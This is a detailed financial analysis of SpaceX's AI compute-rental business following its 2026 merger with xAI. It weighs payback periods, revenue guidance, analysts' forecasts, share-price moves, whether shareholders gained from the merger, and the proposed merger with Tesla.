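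SpaceX's AI segment invested about $44.6 billion in the twelve months to September 2026. To earn that back within a year, the segment would need to average at least $11 billion in adjusted EBITDA a quarter through September 2027, more than twice the latest figure. It could reach that average if SpaceX brings in the revenue it expects in December and its margins hold.

### Power, idle time and ageing chips

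Electricity has little effect on the payback period. If cooling and other equipment add 30% to the chips' power consumption and power costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt of chips uses about $0.9 billion of electricity a year, which is 2% to 3% of a rent of $30 billion to $50 billion. Interest costs more, and a simple payback calculation leaves it out. At 8%, borrowing the price of a gigawatt costs $2.4 billion to $4 billion in the first year.

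Idle time can lengthen the payback period much more. If a chip earns rent for only nine months of the year, a 12-month payback takes 16 months. The calculation also usually starts when the chip begins to earn, so it leaves out the earlier months, when SpaceX has already paid for land, buildings and power equipment.

Tenants are committed to the full fee for about six months, so even a chip that could pay for itself in ten months will do so only if the tenant stays or a new one pays a similar rent. The Primer Desk, an anonymous financial commentary, calls the AI segment "a leveraged wager on demand terminable at ninety days". That is harsh, but in a downturn SpaceX would have to cut the rents it charges while still making its lease payments to Apollo's company.

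A short payback period protects SpaceX against ageing chips. If a chip has earned back its price after a year, a better model in the third year can't turn the purchase into a loss, as it could if payback took two or three years. Rents over the next twelve months therefore matter more to SpaceX than how long its chips last.

SpaceX would still need outside investors in 2027 even if its computing capacity really did earn back its price in a year. Those earnings could pay for doubling capacity in that year, or nearly tripling it if the company spent every dollar on new chips as soon as it came in. SpaceX wants to go from at most 3 gigawatts to 13, more than four times as much.

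## What the forecasts for future revenue rest on

SpaceX can pay for ten more gigawatts in 2027 only if investors believe its revenue will keep growing. The figures for future revenue range from $33 billion in a single quarter to $1 trillion in a year. The table lists them from most to least binding.

| Kind of statement | Latest figure | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Backlog | $63 billion, of which $42 billion is due within 12 months | Contracts that customers have signed |
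| Company guidance | $33 billion to $37 billion of revenue in Q1 2027 | Managers' forecast for one quarter |
| Run rate | $100 billion a year, based on December 2026 | Managers' forecast for one month, times twelve |
| Analysts' forecasts | For example, $153 billion or $218 billion of revenue in 2027 | Outsiders' calculations, partly based on guidance |
| Chief executive's target | $500 billion to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 | Musk's expectations for capacity and rents |

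The backlog is the only one of these figures that customers are obliged to pay. If the others turn out too high, SpaceX loses credibility and its shares may fall.

### Backlog and guidance

SpaceX's backlog grew by a third in three months, from $47.5 billion at the end of June (Axios, *SpaceX tops revenue expectations in first earnings report after IPO*, 2026). Some of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue over that time came from contracts already in the backlog, so it must have signed well over $15 billion of new business.

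The backlog leaves out much of the revenue SpaceX expects. Anthropic's commitment of up to $120.5 billion is nearly twice the backlog, so much of it can't be included, presumably because Anthropic can cancel at 90 days' notice. Households' monthly Starlink payments probably add little to the backlog. Musk also prefers short rental contracts, which keep the backlog small, because he expects computing power to become more valuable, according to Boursorama's *SpaceX sur orbite après ses résultats, les analystes apprécient* (2026).

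Guidance is what a company's managers tell investors to expect. In August, SpaceX gave no formal revenue guidance for the third quarter or the full year, according to Patra and Kapadia (2026) in *SpaceX postQ*. Keith reports that in October, Johnsen forecast revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027. That is seven to eight times the revenue of the first quarter of 2026. Managers tend to choose guidance they expect to meet, since investors can check it within months. But they can change it, as SpaceX did when it doubled its capex plan for the fourth quarter.

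The largest tenants can hardly leave before the end of March, so the main risk to the first-quarter figure is late delivery. If Starlink, rockets, Cursor and X earn as much as they did in the third quarter, with Cursor counted for a full three months, they will bring in about $9 billion. Renting out computing power would then have to bring in about $26 billion to meet the guidance. SpaceX expects to start the quarter with 2.5 to 3 gigawatts. If it averages 3 to 4 over the quarter, each gigawatt must earn $26 billion to $35 billion a year, roughly twice what tenants paid per gigawatt in the third quarter. New chips reportedly rent for more than that, so the guidance is plausible if SpaceX installs them on time.

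### What a $100 billion run rate requires

A run rate of $100 billion means revenue of $8.33 billion in one month. SpaceX averaged $4.86 billion a month in the third quarter, a run rate of $58 billion, so December's revenue has to be about 72% higher than that monthly average.

To reach the target, SpaceX's revenue has to grow about 14% a month over the four months from the middle of the third quarter to the middle of December. It grew about 23% a month between the second and third quarters, so SpaceX can reach the target even if growth slows considerably.

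Contracts it has already signed could supply nearly all of the increase:

| | $ billion a month |
|---|---|
| Average month in Q3 2026 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic, at its December fee | +1.4 |
| Google, at its full fee | up to +0.9 |
| Six-month contracts that began in October | up to +1.1 |
| Cursor, for a full month | +0.2 |
| **December 2026** | **up to 8.5** |

The total is a maximum, because Google was already paying a reduced fee in the third quarter and the six-month contracts may include part of Anthropic's extra capacity, which would then be counted twice. Without those contracts, the total is $7.4 billion, but Starlink's growth would make up some of the difference. According to SpaceX's transcript, Musk said on the August call that $100 billion was "not a question mark" and that SpaceX would get there if it "basically did nothing". That was only a mild exaggeration. Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX’s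 Transformative Catalysts Are Closer Than They Appear, Says Evercore* (2026) reports that the investment bank Evercore forecast $104 billion shortly before the October results.

SpaceX's 2026 revenue will be far below $100 billion. If monthly revenue climbs steadily to $8.33 billion, the total will be about $22 billion for the fourth quarter and about $49 billion for the year.

The abbreviation ARR is also confusing. Financial Express (2026) explains it as annual recurring revenue, a measure that software firms use for subscriptions. SpaceX uses it for the run rate, which would count revenue from a one-off rocket launch in December twelve times.

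The first-quarter guidance implies revenue of $11 billion to $12.3 billion a month, at least 32% more than the December target of $8.33 billion. Either growth will speed up after the new year or SpaceX expects December to beat its target.

### What analysts expect for 2027

Analysts disagree mainly about what will happen after March. After the results, the bank RBC nearly doubled its forecast for 2027 revenue, from $111.3 billion to $218.4 billion, Boursorama reports. Its competitor Needham raised its forecast from $128.7 billion to $152.9 billion and noted that tenants can cancel with 90 days' notice.

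If first-quarter revenue is $35 billion, the middle of SpaceX's guidance, Needham's forecast implies an average of $39 billion in each of the other three quarters, 12% more than in the first. RBC's implies $61 billion, or 75% more. RBC's forecast therefore depends on most of the planned new capacity coming online and being rented, while Needham's requires very little of it.

Glenn Thum of PhillipCapital is more cautious still. He warned that limits on power and cooling could keep 2027 revenue below the $132 billion to $148 billion obtained by annualising the first-quarter guidance, according to Asianet Newsable's *This SpaceX Bear Flips To Being A Bull*. Those limits could stop revenue from growing, but it would fall below the first-quarter level only if SpaceX also lost tenants or accepted lower rents.

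Analysts' revenue forecasts have been too low so far. Second-quarter revenue was 14.6% above their average forecast. Patra and Kapadia report that analysts then raised their third-quarter forecast to $13 billion. Third-quarter revenue was still 12% above that. Hargreaves Lansdown wrote in October that, even based on its more conservative numbers, revenue estimates would likely have to at least double.

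These forecasts, however, depend partly on what SpaceX tells analysts. The broker Cantor Fitzgerald raised its price target for the shares from $246 to $345 and cited Musk's range of $500 billion to $1 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX’s Q3 Beat Has Analysts Looking Beyond Starlink To AI And Starship*. When analysts cite Musk's figures, their agreement with him adds little evidence for his target.

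### Musk's targets

In August, Musk said SpaceX's internal projection for reaching $1 trillion in annual revenue had moved from 2031 to 2030, with a "non-zero chance" of 2029. On the October call, he said annualised revenue could reach $500 billion to $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In a later post quoted by Financial Express, he wrote that $1 trillion of revenue in 2028 was "no longer impossible".

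The 2027 figure is a run rate and the others are full-year revenue, so the dates appear to move faster than they do. Still, a run rate of $500 billion at the end of 2027 would be five times what SpaceX expects for December 2026, and $1 trillion would be ten times.

Gerut (2026), in *Elon Musk delivers ‘totally nuts’ plan for moon robots*, describes growth from the second quarter's $7.8 billion to $1 trillion a year as tenfold. That quarter's revenue annualises to $31 billion, so the increase would be 32-fold. It would be tenfold only from $100 billion a year, which SpaceX had not yet reached. Melissa Otto of S&P Global told Gerut that $1 trillion was possible if SpaceX kept accelerating, but called it "a show-me story".

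Before the October results, the investment bank TD Cowen forecast that revenue would grow 62% a year from 2026 to 2031, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*. Revenue would then increase elevenfold, to between $500 billion and $550 billion in 2031. TD Cowen recommends buying the shares and has since raised its long-term estimates, but its original forecast for 2031 was only about half of what Musk expected for 2030.

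Musk seems to have calculated his range for 2027 by multiplying capacity by rent. The table shows what SpaceX would earn in a year if it rented out every chip. The lowest rent is roughly what tenants paid per gigawatt in the third quarter, and the highest is about what SpaceX says new contracts bring in.

| Capacity at the end of 2027 | $15 billion per gigawatt | $30 billion per gigawatt | $50 billion per gigawatt |
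|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 gigawatts (Evercore's forecast before the results) | $98 billion | $195 billion | $325 billion |
| 13 gigawatts (SpaceX's plan) | $195 billion | $390 billion | $650 billion |
| 20 gigawatts (a slim chance, in Musk's view) | $300 billion | $600 billion | $1,000 billion |

Starlink and rockets would add about $28 billion a year at their third-quarter rate. SpaceX would therefore reach $500 billion only if it completes its building plan and rents out nearly all of the capacity at close to today's best prices, or if it builds far more than planned. The top of Musk's range would require 20 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt.

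It would also need many more customers. Anthropic, by far the largest tenant, will pay about $37 billion a year from December. Renting out $470 billion of computing power would take nearly 13 tenants of that size. Few companies could afford that much, and so many new chips would probably lower the rent.

### Ten gigawatts in one year

To meet its 2027 plan, SpaceX needs to install 5 million to 7 million new processors, assuming each draws as much power as a current Nvidia chip. At October's rate of roughly 200,000 a month, it would install 2.4 million in a year, so it has to average two to three times that rate in 2027.

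Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX had an "understanding" with Nvidia that it would receive a very significant share of Nvidia's processors in 2027. That is a weaker commitment than an order, though the lease with Apollo's company has since secured financing for some of the processors. Other buyers also want them, and Musk said that summer that memory chips were the bottleneck.

By October, Musk considered power, cooling and other infrastructure a tighter limit than chips, according to TNOnline's *Musk projeta receita recorrente anual da SpaceX* (2026). Data centres that cannot get enough electricity from the grid often run gas turbines on site. Manufacturers cannot make turbine blades fast enough, and Boursorama reports that this shortage adds 12 to 18 months to delivery. A turbine ordered in October 2026 and subject to this delay would arrive in late 2027 at the earliest, too late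 for most of that year's building. Musk wants SpaceX to make the blades itself, using what it knows from rocket engines. The skills are related, but SpaceX would have to start a new kind of production and supply its own sites within the same year.

Each site also needs land and permits. When Adam Jonas of Morgan Stanley asked in August how confident Musk was about permits, chips and turbines, Musk spoke about power equipment and Nvidia but not permits. He did assume that about a quarter of the power projects would take longer than expected.

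Analysts who are positive about SpaceX doubt the schedule too. Just before the October results, Evercore raised its 2027 capacity forecast to 6.5 gigawatts, half of what SpaceX now plans. Bernstein, which also recommends the shares, stresses the energy shortage and the ambitious timetable. Since August, however, SpaceX has raised its capacity goal for the end of 2026.

### Starship and computing in orbit

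The targets beyond 2027 depend much more on Starship. *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), the May version of SpaceX's prospectus, warned that the company's growth strategy requires "the successful development of Starship at scale". The rocket is supposed to launch both a new generation of Starlink satellites, called V3, and orbital data centres.

Musk argues that Starlink's revenue could grow tenfold even if the price of data fell by nine tenths. Each V3 satellite can carry about ten times as much data as the current model, and SpaceX plans to launch about ten times as many, which would give a hundred times the capacity. Tenfold growth from the third quarter's annual rate of $21 billion would bring revenue to $210 billion a year. In October, Musk spoke of "several hundred billion dollars a year".

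The calculation assumes that customers will buy a hundred times as much data, a demand Musk expects robots and AI systems to create. It also assumes a launch rate far above Starship's current one. In August Musk predicted at least one flight a day in about a year, while Morningstar, an investment research firm, expects SpaceX to reuse Starship's upper stage only by late 2028, which would allow several launches a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Eyes Best Week In Nearly 3 Months*.

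Starship's schedule has already slipped. In August, Musk said that Flight 14 would probably take place at the end of the month and that SpaceX would try to catch the upper stage with its launch tower. The rocket flew in September, and both stages came down in the sea. It reached orbit for the first time and deployed all 26 satellites, but one engine on each stage shut down early, so SpaceX shortened the flight. SpaceX planned to try to catch both stages on Flight 15 in November, and Musk thought it would probably succeed.

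Computing in orbit is even less certain. *SpaceX shares tumble as AI costs soar in first earnings report*, a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, calls the strategy "expensive and largely unproven" and puts the cost of developing Starship at $15 billion so far. If orbital computing fails, it would have little effect on the 2027 targets, because the ten gigawatts planned for that year are on the ground. The failure would matter more for later growth, because SpaceX would have to keep finding land and power on Earth.

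### Why the shares fell in August and rose in October

SpaceX's shares fell 13.6% the day after the August results and rose 7.8% the day after the October results. Press reports put the October rise anywhere from 2% to 10% because many quote after-hours or opening prices, which are harder to compare than closing prices.

| | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Close before the results | $125.33 | $147.79 |
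| Close one day later | $108.27 | $159.31 |
| Two days later, when insiders' shares became tradable | about $115 | $147.06 |
| Change over two days | about −8% | −0.5% |

The August prices come from International Business Times' *SpaceX Shares Plunge 13.6% After First Public Earnings* (2026), except the one in the third row, which comes from a report published during the day. The first two October prices come from finanzen.at's *Stock Market Today, Oct. 20* (2026) and *Stock Market Today, Oct. 21* (2026).

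Capex helps explain the difference. It was about $5 billion above forecasts in the second quarter but matched them in the third, because analysts had raised their estimates sharply in between. Share prices already reflect what investors expect, so heavy spending they foresaw gives them no new reason to sell. The size of the revenue surprise does not explain the difference, since it was slightly larger in August.

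Otto told Gerut that second-quarter AI capex was more than double what analysts had expected. Patra and Kapadia, who also work at S&P Global, put it 47.5% above expectations, which fits the company-wide figures much better.

SpaceX surprised investors again in October by announcing that capex would double in the fourth quarter, but this time it also gave them a revenue forecast. Annualized, its first-quarter guidance comes to at least $132 billion, more than RBC or Needham had expected for all of 2027. Investors also had a profit more than twice as large as forecast and evidence that the earlier spending was bringing in rent, whereas in August they had a quarterly loss and a run-rate target for December.

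Two other things make the contrast look sharper. The shares had risen 9% in the hours before the August results, according to *SpaceX races toward Musk’s $1 trillion dream* (Condon, 2026), so about $10 of the next day's $17 fall only reversed that gain. On the October call, Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla, his electric car company, had set up committees to examine a merger, which may have attracted some buyers.

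Both reports also came two trading days before the end of a lock-up, a period after a listing during which employees and early investors may not sell. The end of a lock-up often lowers the price because more shares can come onto the market. In August, up to 911.5 million shares became tradable, more than doubling the 640 million sold in the listing, according to Scripps News' *More than 900 million SpaceX shares unlock today*. Investors who feared heavy selling had a reason to sell before the lock-up ended, but the shares rose about 6% on the day it did.

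The order was reversed in October. Up to 1.3 billion shares became tradable on 22 October, the largest release so far but a smaller addition relative to the shares already on the market. Investors may have worried less beforehand after the rebound in August. The shares fell 7.7% on the day of the release and closed slightly below their price before the results. CoinGape's *SPCX Stock Price Falls 5% as $200B in SpaceX Shares Unlock* reported only part of that fall because it was published before the close. The timing suggests that insiders sold or that others expected them to, but prices alone cannot show who was selling.

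Analysts' price targets, the prices they expect the shares to reach, mostly rose and remained higher. JPMorgan more than doubled its target to $500. Morningstar raised its estimate of what a share is worth from $62 to $70, less than half the market price. It warned that investors might have to wait decades for profits to justify the valuation.

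## Whether SpaceX's shareholders lost or gained from the merger

The people who owned SpaceX shares before the merger in February 2026 had invested in rockets and satellites. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI, an AI company, at $250 billion. SpaceX paid in its own shares, so its earlier shareholders kept 80% of the combined company. They gave up a fifth of the business they already owned in exchange for a stake in xAI. In February Barron's, an American investment weekly, called SpaceX the main loser of the deal, but seven months later it wrote that it had been wrong.

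### The case against the merger

Critics argued that the price for xAI was too high and that Musk had set it with nobody negotiating against him. They also argued that xAI was using up cash and that SpaceX would have to supply more, and they doubted that AI would ever earn enough to make up for these costs.

xAI was using about $1 billion a month, according to Bloomberg figures that The Decoder cited and a Financial Times report cited by Semafor. Musk disputed the number, but SpaceX's accounts for 2025 later bore the critics out.

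SpaceX could not easily afford that. It had earned roughly $8 billion in EBITDA in 2025, according to a Reuters report cited in Axios' *SpaceX deal for xAI puts Elon Musk to the test* (2026). A drain of $12 billion a year would exceed that by half, before any spending on satellites. Greg Martin of Rainmaker Securities, a firm that trades shares in private companies, told Barron's that SpaceX had been a great company on its own, while xAI had little revenue and used a lot of money. wallstreet-online's *Dieser Deal dreht alles*, which summarises his remarks, concludes that xAI needed SpaceX more than SpaceX needed xAI. The columnist Thomas Black, in *Musk's AI Startup Is a Payload SpaceX Can't Afford* (2026), called xAI a "financial anchor" around SpaceX's neck.

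In *Four theories about the SpaceX*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, described the merger as a kind of bailout. By his calculation, it valued SpaceX at sixty times its 2025 revenue and xAI at a thousand times. He wrote that if he owned SpaceX shares, he would feel that Musk "way overpaid for his own company". He thought SpaceX could have bought Anthropic for not much more.

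The multiple of a thousand depends on what counts as xAI's revenue. At a price of $250 billion, it implies revenue of $250 million, which is what xAI earned in six months, according to Catenaa. At that rate, a full year's revenue would be $500 million and the multiple would be 500. The AI segment's 2025 revenue, including X's advertising, was $3.2 billion, which gives a multiple of 78. Marcus seems to have overstated the gap. But even 78 is higher than the multiple for SpaceX's own business, which the deal valued at roughly 65 times revenue, and the AI segment had grown only 8% in two years.

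xAI's valuation had also risen very quickly. It stood at about $113 billion in March 2025, just after xAI took over X, and more than doubled in the eleven months that followed. wallstreet-online considers the old Twitter investors the real winners. The fund company Fidelity had written off about 80% of its Twitter stake by 2024, and investors who held on ended up with SpaceX shares.

Musk's control of both companies made the price harder to trust. When two unrelated companies merge, the buyer's managers try to pay less and the seller's managers try to get more. SpaceX and xAI were also both still private. The D&O Diary (2026), a blog on directors' legal liability, cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine as saying that two listed companies under Musk would have needed committees of independent directors, outside advisers, a formal opinion that the price was fair and a shareholder vote, and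 would probably have faced a lawsuit.

An xAI investor quoted by Semafor called the deal a win for both sides but a bigger one for xAI's shareholders, because xAI "on its own" was "not that good". The Scottish investment firm Baillie Gifford, which Guardian columnist Nils Pratley named as a minority shareholder in SpaceX, was fairly relaxed about the merger. Catenaa reports that Peter Singlehurst, an investor at the firm, compared it to Tesla's 2016 purchase of SolarCity, another Musk company. Investors had doubted that deal at first, but Singlehurst thought it had turned out well. Marcus cited the same purchase as a warning.

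The doubts about future earnings rested mainly on Grok. In a survey of 100 technology chiefs at large companies, cited by The Decoder, 78% used OpenAI's models and 44% Anthropic's, while xAI did not register. Marcus saw no obvious business model or market niche. As late as 23 June, McIntyre (2026) wrote in *Grok Was Always Going To Cripple SpaceX* that Musk would never see a return on his data centres. By then, SpaceX had signed its rental contracts with Anthropic and Google. Ehsan (2026) had put them at $26 billion a year in *Elon Musk Just Created $26 Billion a Year for SpaceX*, published on the same website two weeks earlier.

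### Musk's reasons

Musk justified the merger almost entirely by plans for data centres in orbit. He wrote that space-based AI was "obviously the only way to scale" (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). A few days earlier, SpaceX had applied for permission to launch up to a million AI satellites, according to Electrek. The announcement also described an "innovation engine" that would unite rockets, satellite internet, AI and X. Fortune (2026) noted that Musk's post did not mention Grok.

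Marcus replied that a joint venture might have been enough to put xAI's computers on SpaceX's satellites. His objection is reasonable, since companies often rent and supply equipment to each other without merging, as SpaceX now does with Anthropic.

Brett Winton of ARK made a more financial case for the merger, according to Asianet Newsable's *SpaceX Tie-Up Could Give xAI A Massive Compute Edge*. He argued that SpaceX was going to bet heavily on computing power with or without xAI, because most of its future launches would carry AI hardware. Owning xAI would let SpaceX's shareholders receive more of the gains if the bet paid off. He also said xAI could raise money much more cheaply as part of SpaceX.

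The argument that the merger would make borrowing cheaper proved right within weeks, when SpaceX replaced the debts of X and xAI with a loan that cost about half as much. However, lenders charged less because SpaceX now backed the debt, so part of xAI's saving came from SpaceX's shareholders taking on more risk.

### Barron's changes its verdict

On 14 September 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported Barron's retraction in *Как же мы ошибались насчет SpaceX* ("How wrong we were about SpaceX"). In iXBT's translation, Barron's wrote that it had called SpaceX the main loser of the February merger, but that SpaceX's shareholders now seemed to have gained from it. The original English wording may differ slightly.

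Barron's gave two reasons. Revenue had grown faster than anyone expected, and this had radically changed the forecasts for near-term profit and long-term cash flow. iXBT added that analysts now expected the AI business to bring in about $60 billion of revenue in 2027.

The retraction came five weeks before the October results, so Barron's could have known only the August figures, which showed second-quarter AI revenue of $2.56 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the segment. A forecast of $60 billion was nearly six times that quarter's annualized AI revenue. The Anthropic and Google contracts of May and June would supply $26 billion of it if both ran all year, so more than half had to come from business that SpaceX had yet to sign or had only just signed.

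The forecast began to look low in October. To meet its guidance for the first quarter of 2027, SpaceX needs about $26 billion from computing power alone. If the AI business keeps up that pace, it will pass $60 billion around the middle of the year.

But Barron's reasons are not enough to show whether shareholders gained. Faster revenue growth helps them only if the revenue exceeds the cost of producing it, including the chips. Forecasts of profit and cash flow address this, but in September they were still forecasts, and the segment they covered had never reported an operating profit. The share price also offered little evidence of a gain. The day after the August results, it closed only 3% above its level in the merger.

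### The criticisms after the October results

The AI segment's monthly cash outflow is now almost four times the February figure that alarmed the critics. In the third quarter its capex exceeded its adjusted EBITDA by $11.5 billion, or $3.8 billion a month. In 2025 the segment was losing money before it bought any equipment. It now covers its running costs comfortably, and the outflow is spending on chips and buildings that it can rent out.

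SpaceX had to fund the AI business, as Martin and Black expected, but most of the money came from the people who bought shares in June and very little from Starlink. That spares the older businesses for now. If the AI business disappoints, SpaceX will still owe interest and rent on its chips, and Starlink will have to help pay.

Marcus's complaint about the price has held up worst. Excluding Cursor, which SpaceX bought separately, the AI segment's third-quarter revenue comes to about $28 billion a year, so the $250 billion SpaceX paid for xAI is nine times revenue. SpaceX as a whole traded at about 31 times its annualised revenue in early December. Some of the segment's growth came from the $40 billion SpaceX put into it in the first nine months of 2026, but adding that to the purchase price raises the multiple only to about ten.

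The merger looks worse for shareholders when judged by profit instead of revenue. The segment's quarterly operating income of $431 million comes to $1.7 billion a year, a 0.7% return on the $250 billion price. Excluding share-based pay connected with Cursor, the return is 2.6%. Investors could have earned 5% on American government bonds in November. There is less reason to doubt that AI will earn enough than there was in February, when the segment was making heavy losses, but the return does not yet justify the price. Most of the revenue also depends on tenants who can leave within months.

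The improvement came from rented data centres, with little from Grok. South (2026) writes in *SpaceX Just Reported a 161% Jump in Quarterly Revenue* that the quarter's most important item had nothing to do with rockets or satellites. SpaceX's coding platform, Grok Build, even offers OpenAI's models alongside its own, and OpenAI agreed in early December to continue the arrangement, according to *SpaceX Aktie fällt unter den Ausgabepreis* (2026).

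So the critics judged Grok fairly well but overlooked the chips. Marcus compared xAI with its rivals by users, prestige and corporate focus, which is how one would judge an AI laboratory. The research firm Sacra's *Why SpaceX acquired xAI* ranked Grok only fifth among AI models by adoption, but ranked xAI second among AI laboratories, behind Google, by the computing power it owned. Much of that equipment already existed when the companies merged. SpaceX had 1.0 gigawatts of capacity in March, and the 325,000 processors that Anthropic rented in May need about half of that.

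Musk did not predict this revenue either. He promised data centres in space, but the revenue comes from renting out chips in Tennessee and Mississippi to Grok's competitors. The merger may have been a good deal for reasons that neither he nor his opponents gave much weight in February.

The results don't resolve the complaint about Musk's conflict of interest, because a price can turn out cheap or too high whether one man set it for both sides or the two sides negotiated it carefully. Similar conflicts continue inside the company. SpaceX disclosed more than $20 billion of lease obligations for AI equipment to Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm whose founder, Antonio Gracias, sits on SpaceX's board, according to World Auto Forum's *SpaceX reveals Musk company links, from Cybertrucks and jets to stock investments*. Such leases can be fair, but outside shareholders have to rely on the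 other directors to check.

### The share price as a test

In the simplest sense, SpaceX's shareholders gained if a SpaceX share is worth more today than in the merger. xAI's investors received 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share, and some executives could choose $75.46 in cash instead, according to Wang (2026), in *Exclusive-SpaceX, xAI set share exchange ratio at 0.1433, source says*. Dividing the cash by the ratio gives $526.59 for one SpaceX share.

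In May SpaceX split each share into five, which cut the value per share from $526.59 to about $105.32 without changing anybody's wealth, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Holders Sign Off on 5-for-1 Stock Split Ahead of IPO* (2026). A December price of $131.55 is therefore a gain of 25%. Comparing it with the pre-split $526.59 would wrongly show a loss of 75%.

| | Share price | Compared with $105.32 |
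|---|---|---|
| Listing price, June | $135.00 | +28% |
| Highest price, June | $225.64 | +114% |
| Day after the August results | $108.27 | +3% |
| Lowest price since listing | $104.83 | −0.5% |
| Day after the October results | $159.31 | +51% |
| 4 December, late trading | $131.55 | +25% |

The highest and lowest prices come from finanzen.at's *If You'd Invested $10,000 in SpaceX at Its IPO* (2026). At its lowest, the share had lost everything it had gained since the merger. On nearly any other day the early shareholders were ahead, though how far ahead depended heavily on the day. People who bought at the listing paid $135 a share for a company that already included xAI, and by early December they had made a small loss.

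A higher share price does not show that the merger caused the rise. Starlink's operating income doubled over the year to September, which would have made SpaceX more valuable even without the merger. The starting price is also doubtful, because the two companies set it themselves and had no stock market price to check it against.

### Value per share after dilution

When a company pays for a merger in shares, each existing shareholder owns a smaller part of a larger company. This reduction, called dilution, harms shareholders only if the part they give up is worth more than what they receive.

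Suppose SpaceX really was worth $1 trillion in February. If xAI was worth $250 billion, the early shareholders owned 80% of $1.25 trillion, which is $1 trillion, so they broke even. If xAI was worth nothing, their 80% was worth $800 billion, a loss of a fifth. If xAI was worth $500 billion, their 80% was worth $1.2 trillion, a gain of a fifth. They could lose more than a fifth only if xAI damaged the rest of SpaceX, for example by using up cash needed for Starship.

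The table makes a rough version of the same comparison using third-quarter figures. Someone who owned 1% of SpaceX before the merger owned 0.8% after it, so the table compares 1% of Space and Connectivity's results with 0.8% of the whole company's.

| Q3 2026, $ million | 1% of Space and Connectivity | 0.8% of the whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 70 | 117 |
| Adjusted EBITDA | 39 | 70 |
| Operating income | 24 | 22 |
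| Adjusted EBITDA minus capex | 7 | −86 |

The merger raised this shareholder's part of revenue by two thirds, slightly lowered their part of operating income and turned a small cash surplus into a large outflow. Excluding the share-based pay for Cursor would raise their part of operating income from $22 million to $32 million. Whether the shareholder is better off depends on how much profit the chips behind the $86 million later bring in.

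The table leaves out the shares SpaceX issued after the merger. Fortune (2026) estimated in June that the listing diluted early shareholders by almost 5% and the purchase of Cursor by around 3.5%. Including both would reduce the figures in the last column by about 8%. In return for the new shares, SpaceX received cash from the listing and a fast-growing software business.

Analysts' estimates of SpaceX's value do not settle whether its shareholders gained or lost from the merger. At the listing, Morningstar valued the company at $780 billion, less than half of what investors were paying, according to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026). Even Morningstar's higher October estimate of $70 a share is a third below the merger price, while JPMorgan's target of $500 is nearly five times that price. Morningstar's figure doesn't prove that the merger destroyed value, since Morningstar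 might well have considered SpaceX alone worth much less than $1 trillion. To measure the merger's effect, the same analyst would have to value SpaceX with and without xAI.

### SpaceX without xAI

The early shareholders gained from the merger if they are better off than they would have been had SpaceX never bought xAI. They may have lost even though the share price rose, if it would have risen further without the merger. They could also have gained while the price fell, if it would otherwise have fallen further.

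The merger valued SpaceX alone at $1 trillion, or $105.32 a share. At the December price of $131.55, the same shares are worth about $1.25 trillion. SpaceX's shareholders have gained from the merger so far if SpaceX without xAI would now be worth less than that.

Nobody knows what SpaceX would be worth now without the merger. Rockets and Starlink made an operating profit of $3.8 billion in 2025, so a $1 trillion valuation was about 260 times their yearly profit. Their third-quarter profit is equivalent to $9.4 billion a year. At the same multiple, SpaceX alone would now be worth about $2.5 trillion, and the merger would have cost its early shareholders half of what their shares could have been worth. At half that multiple, it would be worth a little under $1.25 trillion, and they would have roughly broken even.

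A lower multiple is likely, because investors in February were already paying for growth that has since arrived, but how much lower is a guess. In early February SpaceX was reportedly aiming to list at a value of around $1.5 trillion, a target it may have set before xAI joined the company. If SpaceX could have reached and kept that value on its own, its shareholders would be better off without the merger.

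The listing price can't be used to tell whether shareholders lost or gained from the merger, because it already depended on xAI. *How Elon Musk rewrote SpaceX's story* (Tully, 2026) attributes the record debut to Musk's success in convincing investors that AI would power his plans. A company with only rockets and satellites might have raised less money, but it would also have needed far less.

Whether shareholders lost or gained also depends on what SpaceX would have done if it had not merged with xAI. It might have stayed with rockets and Starlink. If Winton is right, it would have built its own data centres, perhaps more slowly and without issuing $250 billion of shares. It might also have formed the joint venture that Marcus suggested, or merged with Tesla, which it was considering at the end of January, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Said to Consider Merger With Tesla or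 xAI* (2026).

Barron's was therefore right to withdraw its February verdict, which assumed the AI business would remain a burden. Its new verdict that shareholders seem to have gained is consistent with the share price and revenue, but the evidence doesn't show that they are better off than they would have been without the merger.

### The merger talks with Tesla

SpaceX and Tesla, which both have Musk as chief executive, are now negotiating the merger that SpaceX passed over in January. *Elon Musk says Tesla-SpaceX merger would be 'a good idea'* (Sinkewicz, 2026) reports that both companies formed their special committees at the request of shareholders, and that Musk said in October that a merger would be a good idea.

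The procedure is much stricter than in February, because both companies now have public shareholders. The venture capitalists Roelof Botha and Randy Glein lead the talks for SpaceX, and three directors, including the chair, Robyn Denholm, lead them for Tesla. SpaceX's committee has hired Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, and Tesla's has hired Evercore, according to Singh's summary of a Financial Times report, *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*. These are largely the safeguards that Levine listed.

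Musk says he cannot join the discussions because he is a "conflicted party". One director, Ira Ehrenpreis, sits on both boards, according to International Business Times' *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger* (2026), though he is not among the five the Financial Times named.

The safeguards protect Tesla's shareholders better than SpaceX's. A majority of all Tesla's shares must approve a merger, and Musk owns only about 20% of them. At SpaceX he controls about 80% of the votes, so the other shareholders could not stop a deal he wants. The Standard's *Tesla and SpaceX race to finalize megamerger terms before Christmas* reports that SpaceX has also said any transaction needs his approval. He stays out of the negotiations but can reject their result, and the directors on both sides know which result he favours.

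Musk's interests on the price may favour SpaceX's shareholders. His votes at the listing imply that he owned roughly 45% of SpaceX's shares, more than twice his percentage of Tesla. If SpaceX overpaid by $100 billion, he would lose about $45 billion as a SpaceX shareholder and recover about $20 billion through Tesla. But part of his SpaceX pay award depends on the company's market value, which a merger would nearly double immediately. Unless the award's terms adjust for acquisitions, he could gain from the merger even if no one else did.

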